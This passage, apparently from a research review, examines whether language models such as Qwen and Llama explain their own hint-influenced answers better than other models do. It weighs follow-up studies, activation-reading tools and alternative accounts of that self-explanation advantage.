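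The test data suggest that the ability to predict how Qwen answers ordinary questions could account for Qwen's whole advantage over Llama. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer for 929 of the 1,395 questions and left it unchanged for 466. A random hint should match the answer Qwen would have given anyway about a quarter of the time, or for roughly 349 questions. That leaves only about 117 questions where Qwen did not follow a hint that conflicted with its own answer. An explainer that had Qwen's answer to each question without the hint, and assumed that Qwen always follows hints, would therefore get an exact match about 92% of the time, compared with the 83.4% that Qwen achieved.

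It also means that showing the explainer Qwen's original answer would help little, because that answer is the hinted option about 92% of the time. Llama's hint was weaker, giving the answer to a "previous, unrelated question", and removing it changed only 518 answers. By the same estimate, Llama did not follow a conflicting hint on about 38% of the questions. For those questions, the original answer would reveal the whole explanation, because an explainer that saw Llama had not chosen the hinted option could infer that the hint had probably made no difference and that the answer would stay the same without it.

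Self-explanation also has a smaller advantage at predicting whether the hint mattered, which is the prediction most relevant to attribution. When explaining Llama, Llama beat Qwen by 2.9 points on this prediction, compared with 7.5 points on predicting the answer without the hint. Adding a line with Llama's original answer to both explainers' prompts would show how much of Llama's advantage remains.

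### Later tests of self-explanation

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by some of the same researchers, using a similar hint task. Training a model to explain itself also changes how it answers, so its training examples gradually go out of date. To limit this, the researchers added a penalty that kept Qwen's answers close to the original ones, but some still changed. When the old and new answers required different explanations, Qwen's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time, although all its training examples described the old behavior.

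The researchers then trained a copy of the original Qwen to explain this altered model. The copy's explanations matched the altered model's behavior 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the altered model's own. The copy did worse even though it was closely related to the altered model and was trained on the right examples.

In another test, Guo and colleagues taught a model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, without any examples of how hints affected those answers. The model still correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of these questions. General knowledge could not supply the answers, so the model had to draw on what it had learned when it was trained to answer the questions. They also found that changes to the model's internal activations tended to shift its answers and explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Both results fit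 the idea that the model explains itself partly by working out its own answers.

The advantage disappeared in an experiment where explainers could see the answer. Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of model families and also trained each model to explain itself and the other. The explainer received the full conversation, including the response, and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter a particular behavior. For example, it might have to predict whether renaming a function's parameters would stop Gemma from misstating the function's range. With 23,944 training examples per explainer, neither model explained itself better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well without training on either model's behavior.

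Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that it requires more training data to appear when behavior is this varied. The advantage could also have disappeared because the explainers saw the response and no longer had to work out what the model had said. The experiment cannot isolate this cause, because its prompts and edits were also much more varied than hints in multiple-choice questions, and its explainers answered only yes or no rather than predicting the new response.

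The same paper tested whether information from inside the explained model helps an explainer that can already see the response. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of changes to Gemma's prompts, with or without tools that describe Gemma's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.814 from the prompt and response alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools therefore did not improve its predictions, though the activations may contain useful information that the tools fail to extract.

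Some evidence suggests that models have more information about themselves than a single answer reveals. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' written explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behavior, even when the other models were stronger. Access to the answer cannot account for this difference, because both explainers had given the same one. The advantage might still come from information about the model's outputs, if its explanations reflect how it would answer related questions.

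*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes mixed evidence. Explainers that read a model's activations usually work better when they start as copies of that model. But in one experiment, models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their answers are) no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. Apparent self-knowledge may therefore sometimes be general reasoning about how language models behave.
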